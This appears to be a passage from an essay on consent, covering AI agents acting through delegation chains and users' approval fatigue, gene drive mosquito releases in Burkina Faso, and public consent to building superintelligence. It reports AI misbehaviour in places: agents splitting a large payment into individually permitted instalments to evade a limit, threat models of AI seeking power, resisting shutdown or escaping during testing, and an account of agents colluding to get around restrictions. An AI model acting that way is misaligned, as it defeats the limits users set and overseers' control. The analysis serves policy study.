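Agents can also pass work to other agents. Suppose Priya asks her agent to sort out some overdue invoices. It gives the bookkeeping to a second agent, which uses a third to deal with the bank. Each may interpret the job a little more broadly than the last, so the third may do things Priya never had in mind.

Haklidir proposes a measure of this scope creep, originally for chains of robots:

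scope creep = 1 − (currently permitted actions that were in the original grant ÷ all currently permitted actions)

If the last agent has ten permitted actions and seven of them were in Priya's original grant, the score is 1 − 7/10, or 0.3. A score of 0 means the original grant included everything the agent may now do, and a score of 1 means it included none of it.

"Permitted" is misleading here because an agent cannot pass on a permission it does not have. Priya has permitted only seven of the ten actions, and the last agent mistakenly treats the other three as permitted. Haklidir obscures this distinction by elsewhere defining the consent that one robot passes to the next as part of the original grant. Under that definition, the score would be zero after the first handover, however badly the second robot had misunderstood.

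The measure also counts every action equally. Suppose the three extra actions are looking up a supplier's opening hours, renaming a file and drafting a reminder. The score is 0.3, but Priya has little to worry about. Another agent, with nineteen actions from the original grant and a new one that empties her savings account, scores only 0.05. The score also depends on how finely somebody divides the list, since "manage files" could count as one action or five.

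A score of zero does not rule out a serious problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is about agents whose individually permitted steps add up to a forbidden result. Priya's agent might pay a €9,000 bill in ten instalments of €900. Each payment is within her limit, but she set the limit so that she would see large bills before they were paid.

Haklidir has a separate warning score that does take severity into account. It combines how irreversible an action is, how long ago the person consented, how many handovers there have been and how vague the original instruction was, each rated from 0 to 1. In one example, a patient agrees to "daily care", and three hours later the last of three robots is about to give her medicine. Irreversibility is rated 0.6, time since consent 0.375, handovers 0.6 and vagueness 0.3. With a weight of 0.4 for irreversibility and 0.2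 for each of the others, the total is 0.495. That is above the chosen threshold of 0.45, so the robot has to ask her again. The weights and threshold are only illustrative, and Haklidir does not rely on them for permanent acts, which always require fresh consent from a person.

The proposal does not yet cover withdrawal, however. Haklidir says that getting a stop signal through a chain of machines quickly enough is an unsolved engineering problem. Priya could tell her own agent to stop while the third agent was already making the payment.

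### Do people read what they approve?

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone proves little. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers use the agent, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

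Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment and had none of their own files to lose. Low stakes could explain why the testers refused so few commands overall, but less easily explain why they refused fewer as the session went on, since the stakes did not change.

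Programmers describe the same habit. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission. Just under half said they read permission requests carefully, about a fifth approved them by default, and a third had become less careful over time. Respondents probably overstated their care, since they were describing their own behavior. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

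Reading an approval request carefully does not help if the request does not explain what the agent will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup program looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the program to run.

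Yan studied 113 people who do not work in software as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task they had given it. One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven that went beyond the task, to the participant. A third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

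The standing rules gave the weakest protection, stopping about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% when people decided on every action and 54% with the AI reviewer, although the difference from the AI reviewer could be due to chance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and when asked they usually approved the action. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133. People in all three groups felt equally in control.

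Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as excessive, and some people may have been happy to add $12 of travel insurance when the agent suggested it. If they read the request and wanted the insurance, they consented to it. It is harder to explain why 45 of the 107 people asked let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet that had nothing to do with the task, although they had no real timesheet to lose.

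People do seem to weigh some requests. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. Users may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous, but they must at least have looked at it. That is some reason to think Zhang and Xu's separate confirmations could work if they were rare.

An agent can make permission requests rare by asking less often about actions that can be undone. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that an "always allow" button reduces interruptions but silently widens what the agent may do. That widening matters much less for actions that Priya can reverse. She could give standing permission for those and have the agent ask before each permanent action, stating plainly that she will not be able to undo the result.

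### Is a habitual yes consent?

Suppose that after sixty harmless requests, Priya clicks "yes" without reading the next one, which permanently deletes seven years of accounts. She has consented if consent is a communication, because clicking is how she tells the agent to go ahead. But if it is a mental act, she probably has not, because she never thought about the deletion.

Either way, valid consent also requires information. Some philosophers think a fair opportunity to understand is enough. On their view, Priya had that opportunity and was careless if the request was unusual, clearly worded and easy to tell apart from the others. She did not have it if the request was a line of code in the same small box as the previous sixty, particularly if the company knew that people stop reading after the first few dozen.

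Software companies have long relied on users agreeing to terms they haven't read. Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, cite a study in which only about 0.2% of people buying software opened the licence terms for at least one second. They agree with the legal scholars Kar and Yu that most such terms are "pseudo-contract", which courts should not enforce. Someone who clicks "I agree" wants to use the product but has not necessarily agreed to every term.

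Similarly, Priya's habitual yes shows that she wants the agent to get on with the job, so the agent can reasonably treat it as permission for the kind of step she has come to expect, but not for destroying her accounts. Salerno and colleagues also advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. If the agent stopped asking because Priya always says yes to deletions, it would be mistaking her tiredness for standing permission.

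Some people deliberately choose not to read the requests. Priya, for example, might prefer an occasional mistake to constant interruptions. That can be a valid choice, like a patient's request that her doctor decide for her, as long as Priya has a realistic idea of how bad a mistake could be. Even if she did not validly consent to losing her accounts, it may be fair for her to bear part of the loss because she was careless.

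An automated check may protect a user better than her own approval clicks. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment, and in August 2026 the company made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans. But the fact that an action passed the check does not show that the user agreed to it. A user who never changes the setting may not even have decided to rely on the check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

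### European law on withdrawing and stopping

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and a person can withdraw it at any time. Withdrawal applies only to personal data and does not make earlier use of that data unlawful. If Priya withdraws her consent, the company behind the agent must stop any use of her data that depended on it, but her withdrawal does not reverse a payment already made.

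Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The person's explicit consent can make such a decision lawful, but they can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. The article mainly helps Priya against decisions that others make about her, such as a bank's automatic refusal of a loan. Whether it helps when her own agent makes a bad choice for her is much less clear.

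Contract law is closer to Priya's problem. *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) explains that in European law an AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot itself consent. Its click binds Priya only if it acts within the authority she gave it. If she allowed it to spend €100 and it orders €400 of wine, the seller generally cannot hold her to the order.

The exception is apparent authority, which broadly means that Priya's behavior gave the seller good reason to believe the agent was allowed to place the order. The law may then bind her to a purchase she never permitted, to protect a seller who reasonably relied on appearances. The EU's new digital identity wallets could make such disputes less common, because they can carry an official statement, which the seller can check, that an agent may spend up to €100 for Priya. Courts can also set a contract aside for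 mistake, fraud or duress, and Rida suggests that an interface that pushes people to click could be evidence of fraud.

A smart contract is a program that carries out an agreement automatically when certain conditions are met. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the EU's Data Act also requires smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements to include a way to terminate or interrupt them safely. The rule does not cover a smart contract that pays Priya's suppliers.

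Even this narrow rule may disappear, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting the smart-contract requirements as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would also amend the GDPR. Member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the proposal had not yet changed the law. A draft report by two parliamentary committees would largely keep the GDPR safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

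## Gene drives: community approval of a release nobody can opt out of

When Priya gives or withdraws a permission, she decides only about her own accounts. Nobody can decide about a gene drive for themselves alone, because it changes the wild mosquitoes that bite everyone in an area. Malaria gives many people a strong reason to want one. In *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* (Think Global Health, 2026), the mosquito biologist Fredros Okumu cites estimates of 282 million malaria cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, with 95% of the burden in Africa.

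A mosquito has two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and normally passes each copy to about half of its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the partner chromosome, so close to 100% of the offspring can inherit it, as *Articulating ethical principles guiding Target Malaria's engagement strategy* explains. The drive can spread even if it does not help the mosquitoes that carry it. Suppose 1% of the copies of a gene in a population contain the drive. If the drive always copied itself and did the mosquitoes no harm, and they mated at random, its share would nearly double in each of the first few generations and pass 99% in the ninth. With ordinary inheritance, it would stay at about 1%. Real drives would spread more slowly, especially one that shrinks the population by reducing fertility.

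Researchers cannot recall these mosquitoes. The drive might fail if the mosquitoes evolved resistance, or scientists might release a second drive to counter the first, but nobody could count on either, so even the first release may be irreversible.

Suppose Aminata lives in a village where researchers want to release such mosquitoes, and she refuses. A surgeon can respect Martin's refusal by not operating on him, but mosquitoes released next door will fly into Aminata's yard. The researchers can respect her refusal only by cancelling the release, even for neighbours who want it.

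### Who has to agree?

Some people think every resident must consent to a release. In 2016, officials in the Florida Keys planned to test genetically modified mosquitoes as a way to fight the Zika virus, though these mosquitoes had no gene drive. Signs reading "No Consent" appeared around the proposed site, and almost 170,000 people signed a petition against the trial. Local people later told the mosquito control board that going ahead without residents' informed consent would violate their human rights.

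Kolopack, Lavery and colleagues (2017) argue in *Informed consent in field trials of gene-drive mosquitoes* that informed consent has only a narrow role, because a mosquito release does not target Aminata in particular. On their view, living nearby does not make her a research subject. Researchers may need her consent if they take her blood, interview her, or use her home as a recorded site for releasing or catching mosquitoes, though an ethics committee can sometimes waive that requirement.

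This argument relies partly on the fact that most trials release only males, which do not bite. That is reassuring if the males are sterile, but males with a gene drive are meant to have offspring, and any daughters that inherit the drive could bite Aminata. A successful drive would also change her risk of catching malaria, which is the purpose of releasing it, so it is harder to say that the researchers are doing nothing to her.

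Even so, requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto. If each of 400 adults in a village independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, all of them would agree less than 2% of the time. By vetoing the release, Aminata would also be deciding for her neighbours, whose children may die of malaria.

According to *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* (Thizy, Pare Toe and colleagues, 2021), the World Health Organization (WHO) considers individual consent inappropriate for an open release in its guidance, except when researchers collect samples or data from people. WHO instead asks for community authorisation, in which a body speaking for a group approves an act that the group's members cannot refuse individually. But there is no consensus on who should give this approval or how.

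Participants at the workshop tried to work this out. Two African scientific bodies and Target Malaria, a non-profit consortium developing gene drive mosquitoes, organised it and invited people from their own professional networks. The participants preferred the term "community agreement", meaning permission on terms that researchers and residents negotiate. They wanted residents to help decide who belongs to the community and who represents it, and warned that relying on chiefs and elders could leave out the concerns of women, for example. Their definition requires informed approval from "all relevant stakeholders". Applied literally, this would restore Aminata's veto, but in practice others are more likely to listen to her and then outvote her.

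Free, prior and informed consent is a stronger claim, which indigenous peoples make about projects that affect them and their land. They must be able to decide through their own institutions, without pressure and before the work begins. This would let a people refuse a release that the national government had approved, although the group could still overrule a dissenting member. The workshop participants thought the idea did not suit Target Malaria well, partly because the project was not working in areas with recognised indigenous peoples. That reason depends on what counts as recognition, because *Motivations and expectations driving community participation in entomological research projects*, a study of a village where Target Malaria worked, describes the Bobo as the indigenous group in the area.

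A national government can also approve a release, much as it approves a dam. Okumu wants African countries to test gene drives themselves instead of dismissing them because of rumours. If the state decides, Aminata is like any citizen who disagrees with a law. State approval has the least to do with her consent, but a state can inspect laboratories, enforce conditions and order researchers to stop.

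All three collective procedures allow the release to go ahead without Aminata's consent, and are meant to make that fair. Jerome Amir Singh (2019), in *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*, asks what researchers owe people who refuse consent or are never asked for it. At the least, researchers owe Aminata honest information, a way to complain, and the same protection against malaria as everyone else.

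### Neighbours and future residents

A gene drive released in Burkina Faso, where Target Malaria has done much of its work, could reach the six countries that border it. Requiring individual consent would become more impractical with every village the mosquitoes reached. If each indigenous people had a separate right to refuse, one could block a release that many others wanted. A national government has no authority to approve the release for people across the border, so neighbouring countries would also need to agree before the first release.

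The workshop participants suggested that in places where researchers only monitor the spread, they could work through local authorities instead of holding intensive discussions in every village. This is reasonable where the mosquitoes are unlikely to arrive. But a village fifty kilometres from the release site may eventually have the same gene drive mosquitoes, and the delay is a poor reason to give it less say.

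People who are not born yet cannot consent to a release. Supporters can appeal to hypothetical consent, since hardly anyone would choose to grow up with malaria. This appeal has some force because waiting also does irreversible harm when children die. But future residents might have preferred another way of fighting malaria, or might have to live with ecological effects that nobody predicted. They can stop using bed nets if something better comes along, but they may be unable to get rid of a gene drive.

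### How Bana agreed

Target Malaria began working in Burkina Faso in 2012. It planned to start with sterile males, move on to other strains that would die out by themselves, and release a gene drive only in the last phase. The first release was in Bana, a village of about 130 family compounds. *Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* (Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues, 2021) is the project's own account of how it sought the village's agreement.

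The team first held 35 interviews and 15 group discussions to learn how the village made decisions and whom it might leave out. They worked with villagers on a glossary for ideas that had no local word, and explained the research with pictures and, later, a play. The team and the villagers discussed at length how to record the decision, because the villagers valued a person's spoken word while the researchers needed written evidence.

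The team then drew up a list of representatives, checked it with groups that included women, young people and ethnic minorities, and asked a meeting of the whole village to confirm it. Four people signed for Bana: the chief, a councillor and two members of the village development council. This was more careful than relying on the chief's signature alone, but the researchers who ran the process also wanted the village to approve.

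They had some evidence that people understood more than before. Between surveys in 2014 and 2019, the share of respondents who wrongly thought that male mosquitoes transmit malaria fell from 78% to 10%, which mattered because the plan was to release males. Only 30% knew in 2019 that mosquitoes mate in swarms, but a villager can probably make a sensible decision without knowing that. A bigger limitation is that the interviewers usually spoke to the head of the household, so the figures are weak evidence of what other adults understood.

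In September 2017, three auditors checked the process against 49 criteria. They praised the team's knowledge of local groups but found gaps in its analysis of how power affected decisions. Target Malaria required its staff to correct the significant gaps before it declared the project ready. However, two of the three auditors came from Target Malaria. An independent auditor with the power to stop the release, like the outside assessor who interviews Martin and Ruth, would have been a better check. The auditors also found that villagers who did casual work for the project played a large part in explaining it to others. These villagers knew the work well, but they may have wanted it to continue.

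On 1 July 2019 the team released about 6,400 sterile modified males, along with about 8,500 unmodified siblings, to learn how long the modified males lived and how far they flew. The release was not meant to reduce malaria. *Mark-release-recapture experiment in Burkina Faso demonstrates reduced fitness and dispersal* reports that the modified males lived shorter lives and flew less far than their siblings. Because they were sterile, they could not pass on the modification. The village of Bana had therefore agreed to something that would end by itself, which is weak evidence that it would accept a permanent gene drive.

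### The halt in August 2025

Target Malaria reported that the national biosafety and environmental agencies and a research ethics committee had approved its next release, and that the villages involved had agreed to it. On 11 August 2025 it released about 16,000 male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan. The mosquitoes had no gene drive, but scientists had modified them to have almost exclusively male offspring, according to *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025).

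TechStory reported that CVAB, a Burkinabè coalition that monitors biotechnology, criticised the project as opaque, risky and dominated by outsiders. On 18 August the authorities sealed the facilities that held modified mosquitoes. The research ministry then announced the end of all the project's activities and said the remaining samples would be destroyed, according to APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*.

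Reports differ on the reasons. Patinvoh (2025) wrote in *Burkina* that the ministry had not clearly given any. According to a published summary of Kupferschmidt's article, there was a disinformation campaign before the raid, and the government cited a lack of public support. This lack of support need not contradict the villages' agreement, since a village can welcome a release that many people elsewhere in the country oppose.

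The government could withdraw its approval within weeks of giving it, despite the villages' agreement. This is sensible for an irreversible act, because a release should need approval at every level and a refusal at any level should stop it. But refusing can also do harm. If Martin refuses surgery for a bad reason, he can say that it is his own body, but a government that stops malaria research because of false rumours may harm children who had no say.

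The withdrawal also came a week after the release. The timing mattered less because the males carried no gene drive, so their modification should disappear over time. If they had carried one, the government could have destroyed every mosquito in the laboratory without stopping those already released.

Letting people withdraw approval until release therefore helps only if they have a real chance to object before then. Researchers could publish a release date and wait perhaps two months, during which the village, the regulator or the government could withdraw its approval. Like the thirty-day wait for sterilisation, this would protect only against doubts that arise in time. Some opponents may not pay attention until they hear that the mosquitoes have been released.

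### Testing in stages and drives that fade out

WHO recommends testing modified mosquitoes in stages, from the laboratory to confined trials to larger open releases, with monitoring after any wider use. Researchers and regulators can stop between stages if the results are bad or a community changes its mind. For gene drives, *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* (2018) recommends a first release area small enough for researchers to talk to residents in person. Researchers should preferably survey what residents know before asking for their approval, and may need an ethics committee or regulator to approve how they plan to ask.

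A community can withdraw its approval between stages of a release only while the released mosquitoes cannot sustain themselves in the wild. Researchers can learn about survival and flight from sterile males, but not about how a drive spreads from one generation to the next. They eventually have to test that in the open, and even a small trial of a self-sustaining drive may be permanent. Holding the trial on an isolated island would lower the risk, though a boat could still carry mosquitoes away. Everyone who would need to approve a full release should therefore have a say before the small trial.

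Some scientists want to build drives that fade out. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues proposed a "daisy-chain" drive. In a three-part version, part C makes part B spread, and B does the same for part A, which carries the useful trait. Nothing makes C spread, so it should become rarer over the generations. B then stops spreading, followed by A. Another design, the threshold drive, spreads only if enough of the local mosquitoes already carry it. If a few carriers crossed a border, the drive should die out there. Researchers could also try to reverse a release by adding large numbers of ordinary mosquitoes.

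Aminata still could not opt out while such a drive was active. But her village, including people born since the last release, would get to decide again each time the researchers needed to repeat it. Repeated releases would cost more, and the researchers would first have to show that a mutation was very unlikely to make the drive permanent. Even after the drive faded, the local ecology might not return to what it had been.

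### Votes on a moratorium

Opponents have repeatedly asked for an international moratorium. In November 2018, governments in the UN Convention on Biological Diversity instead agreed on conditions for releases. Their decision, *Synthetic biology*, calls for a precautionary approach and a risk assessment of each proposed release. It also asks governments, where appropriate, to have "sought or obtained" the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples and local communities whom a release might affect. Because consent need only be "sought", a government could ask, be refused and go ahead anyway. The campaign site GMWatch (2018) hoped that the years needed to write formal guidance on risk would also slow releases. In 2024 the parties to the convention's biosafety protocol welcomed such guidance, but its use is voluntary.

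The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments, campaign groups and indigenous peoples' organisations, came much closer to a moratorium at its October 2025 congress. The proposed *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025) would have called on members not to consider releasing modified wild organisms that can reproduce in nature, including those with gene drives. It failed by one vote, according to *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025) by Beyond GM, which opposes genetic engineering. The same congress adopted a policy on synthetic biology with 88% support, according to *Innovation wins* (2025) by Revive & Restore, which supports biotechnology. IUCN resolutions do not bind governments.

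Governments in the UN Convention on Biological Diversity met in Yerevan in October 2026 and adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on the risk assessment of modified organisms. The convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) announced no moratorium on gene drives. Without one, a government can largely decide for itself whether to release gene-drive mosquitoes, even if they will later cross its borders.

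## Public consent to building superintelligence

Superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, could affect everyone on Earth, whereas a gene drive affects people who live near the mosquitoes that carry it. On 22 October 2025 a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among them.

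The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* would ban building superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be done safely and kept under control, and the project has "strong public buy-in". The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, had counted 134,015 signatures by June 2026, fewer than two for every 100,000 people alive. The signatures show that many people object to the race to build superintelligence, but they don't show what everyone else thinks.

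The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, denies that this is a ban in the usual sense. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him as saying that it simply requires adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers think it might cause human extinction. But the second condition goes further, because nobody could build a superintelligence until the public accepted it, even if every scientist agreed that it would be safe.

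### What would count as buy-in

The statement does not define strong public buy-in, and whether a project has it can depend on who counts as the public. Suppose 70% of Americans approved of building a superintelligence and 70% of Indians opposed it. An American government could call that strong buy-in. But India has about four times as many people, so more than 60% of the two countries' combined population would be opposed, and the system could affect Indians as much as Americans.

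*The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by one of the signatories, argues for a global consensus because without one, everyone would bear the risks but not everyone would benefit. The terms of an agreement could therefore matter as much as the size of the majority supporting it. A farmer in Malawi might accept a small risk if a treaty guaranteed her country the medicines superintelligence produced, and reasonably refuse the same risk without that guarantee.

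Requiring everyone to agree would give each of 8 billion people a veto, so buy-in has to mean some form of community authorisation, as it did for the gene drive trials. After scientists had explained what they knew, people would need to answer a question about a particular kind of system and its safeguards, rather than express general approval of AI. A "no" would have to stop the project, and people would need to be able to change their minds until it became irreversible. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less favourable towards AI after two years of improving attitudes, so approval given one year might not last until the next.

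Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted their systems, although OpenAI's Sam Altman once talked about letting people elect representatives to a governance board.

### Why the step may be irreversible

In a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026, Lord Strasburger described two ways people could lose the chance to undo a mistake by switching an AI system off (Hansard, 2026). An advanced system might improve its own design and build better successors too quickly for anyone to intervene. Or a system might learn that money, influence and protection from shutdown help it achieve its goals, whatever they are, and try to get them. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who had called the debate, quoted a warning from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, that the worst case was "catastrophic,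 irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems".

Building a superintelligence could be hard to reverse even if it obeyed its makers. They could delete it, but other people would still know how to build one, and hospitals and power companies might already depend on it. Governments might also grant an AI permanent rule, but that would be a separate decision.

Superintelligence could become irreversible before the public has a chance to vote on releasing it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that companies used to test a system and then decide whether to release it, but that an advanced system may be able to escape during testing. Earlier, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Dangers of Superintelligent AI*, he had imagined a nine-month training run in which the system becomes superintelligent after two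 months and is already dangerous by the time developers start testing it. If this could happen, people would have to approve the training run itself, because asking them just before release would be too late.

Some experts think superintelligence is a long way off. Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords that the AI researcher Yann LeCun does not expect language models to lead to it. Three days earlier, in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the government had said that people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it. If LeCun is right, the public has more time to decide. But if nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence, it is safer to ask for the public's consent too early than too late.

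### What the polls found

The Future of Life Institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults with its statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the results of the interviews, held between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The pollsters described "superhuman AI" as far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. They told respondents that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that supporters expected enormous benefits, and that critics warned of extreme risks.

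Of those surveyed, 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. About 34% thought developers should first confirm that they could control it and make it safe. Only 16% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. The pollsters classed another 16% as ambiguous.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), only 5% of respondents chose "as quickly as possible" for developing advanced AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because his 95% includes the roughly 11% who would leave development to normal business, where companies do race each other.

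The poll is good evidence of support for the statement's first condition, that superintelligence must be safe, but weaker evidence of support for the second. When the pollsters asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, the most popular answers were international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations. Many people may want trustworthy experts to decide for them, and may not see a referendum as the obvious way to get their consent.

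Some answers also suggest that opinions are unsettled. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was their most popular option, so some must have supported both.

Two polls from 2026 seem to conflict on whether voters want a ban on advanced AI. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a campaign document, reports a March survey of 1,004 likely voters in which 69% wanted to prohibit superintelligence for the time being. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%.

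The difference probably comes from the questions. Someone who wants to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe may not want to ban all more powerful systems, and may see mandatory standards as the way to find out what is safe. The June poll is more informative about policy because, as the AI Policy Institute explains, most questions paired each option with the strongest objection to it, so people had to give something up whichever they chose. But all three polls came from organisations that want stricter rules for AI, and they asked only Americans.

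### Citizens' assemblies and the House of Lords

In a citizens' assembly, a small group of ordinary people hears evidence and discusses it before making recommendations. This can show what people think once they have had time to learn about a subject. But approval of AI in hospitals or schools would not extend to superintelligence, so an assembly would have to discuss superintelligence specifically and say under what conditions, if any, its members would let anyone build it. Even then, a small group could advise a country but could not consent on its behalf.

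A parliament has more authority to decide for others, although the House of Lords is unelected. In the January debate, Lord Hunt asked whether the government planned to propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligence. He repeated Baroness Harding's comparison with Baroness Warnock's committee on fertility treatment. The committee proposed a 14-day limit on experiments on human embryos at a time when nobody could keep an embryo alive for more than two days. Parliament made the limit law in 1990.

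This is a good precedent for deciding before a technology exists. But a 14-day limit is easy to check, whereas a limit on superintelligence would need a test for how close a system is to it, and researchers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it.

Several peers agreed about the danger but doubted that a moratorium was possible. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium was highly desirable but unrealistic while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko thought nobody could enforce it. He preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a consultation on whether to require companies to open their models to safety tests. Lord Markham feared that if Britain and its allies stopped alone, North Korea or al-Qaeda might build superintelligence first. He argued that such a project would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, and that whoever succeeded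 first might take everything.

Lord Hunt pointed out that governments had negotiated arms treaties during the Cold War, and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would support a pause if everyone else joined. This answers Markham's objection to a one-sided moratorium, but not his worry about groups that would cheat.

Baroness Lloyd of Effra, speaking for the government, defended its policy of regulating most AI where people use it, through existing regulators. She did not commit the government to seeking a moratorium. Lord Clement-Jones had already argued that this policy would fail, because regulators may lose control of a system more capable than they are before they can regulate how anyone uses it.

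Other governments took up the subject later in the year. In September 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomed calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions. Four days later, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) responded to a joint statement by heads of state, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", by urging immediate limits on AI that improves itself. An international agreement could cover far more of the people affected than a decision by Britain alone, but it would still be weak evidence of consent in countries where people cannot vote their government out.

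### Can anyone know what they would be agreeing to?

Yampolskiy thinks the public cannot consent to building superintelligence, however many people vote yes. He told Fridman that building it means experimenting on 8 billion people without their permission, and that "even if they want to give you consent, they can't", because consent must be informed. In his view, nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, explain its decisions or control it, so nobody can tell people what they would be agreeing to.

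He illustrates this with testing. A tester can check that a flight-booking program never picks a departure after the date the traveller has to arrive. Nobody can write similar checks for a system that invents new physics, because nobody knows what it will invent.

However, people do validly agree to things they cannot predict in detail. The first patient to take an experimental drug can consent without knowing what it will do to her, as long as she knows the main possibilities, including her own death, and how little her doctors know about the odds. A voter could learn the same things about superintelligence. Yampolskiy's own *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) acknowledges that some predictions remain possible. For example, we can be sure that a strong chess program will beat a beginner even if we can't predict its moves.

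Yampolskiy also predicts, with more than 99% confidence, that AI will eventually cause human extinction. If he is right, the public could be told of this danger, and people who understood it could give an informed refusal. Anyone who understood it and still consented would be making a reckless but informed choice.

Superintelligence also differs from the experimental drug in who bears the risk, and this difference is harder to address. The patient risks only her own life, while someone who votes for superintelligence also risks the life of the neighbour who voted against it. However well informed the voters are, one person's consent does not count as another's. The public's decision would therefore need to meet a higher standard than a patient's, with stronger evidence of safety and a larger majority.

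Fridman replied to Yampolskiy that developers could learn from each model what the next one might do. In 2024, he found it implausible that AI would jump from helping people write emails to destroying civilisation. Yampolskiy answered that testers can find only the dangers they think to look for. He also thinks small accidents work like vaccines, because people see that a disaster killed only twelve and carry on. In September 2026 he gave a new example in which, by his account, thousands of OpenAI's agents had worked together to get around their restrictions, and it took months for anyone to notice. That incident weakens Fridman's reply, since gradual progress helps only if people notice what each model is doing, although people did eventually notice and could learn from it.

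The two sides disagree most about whether research could ever make superintelligence predictable enough. The 2025 statement leaves that open, since its ban would end if scientists and the public were satisfied. Yampolskiy compares a superintelligence that never makes a dangerous mistake to a perpetual motion machine, and wants a permanent ban. If he is right, the statement's conditions can never honestly be met, and its ban would also be permanent.

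### Is using AI a form of consent?

Some people argue that the public has already agreed, by using AI. ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch. People's behavior is often better evidence of what they want than their answers to pollsters, because they can say they disapprove of a product and still use it every day.

The journalist Sigal Samuel answered this argument in *Our use is our consent*, a Vox newsletter (Samuel, 2024). She writes that many users do not know AI's real downsides, such as how much energy it consumes, and that many feel they have to use it to keep up at work, as she feels she has to be on X. She also argues that agreeing to use a chatbot is not agreeing to the larger project of building a general intelligence that outstrips humans.

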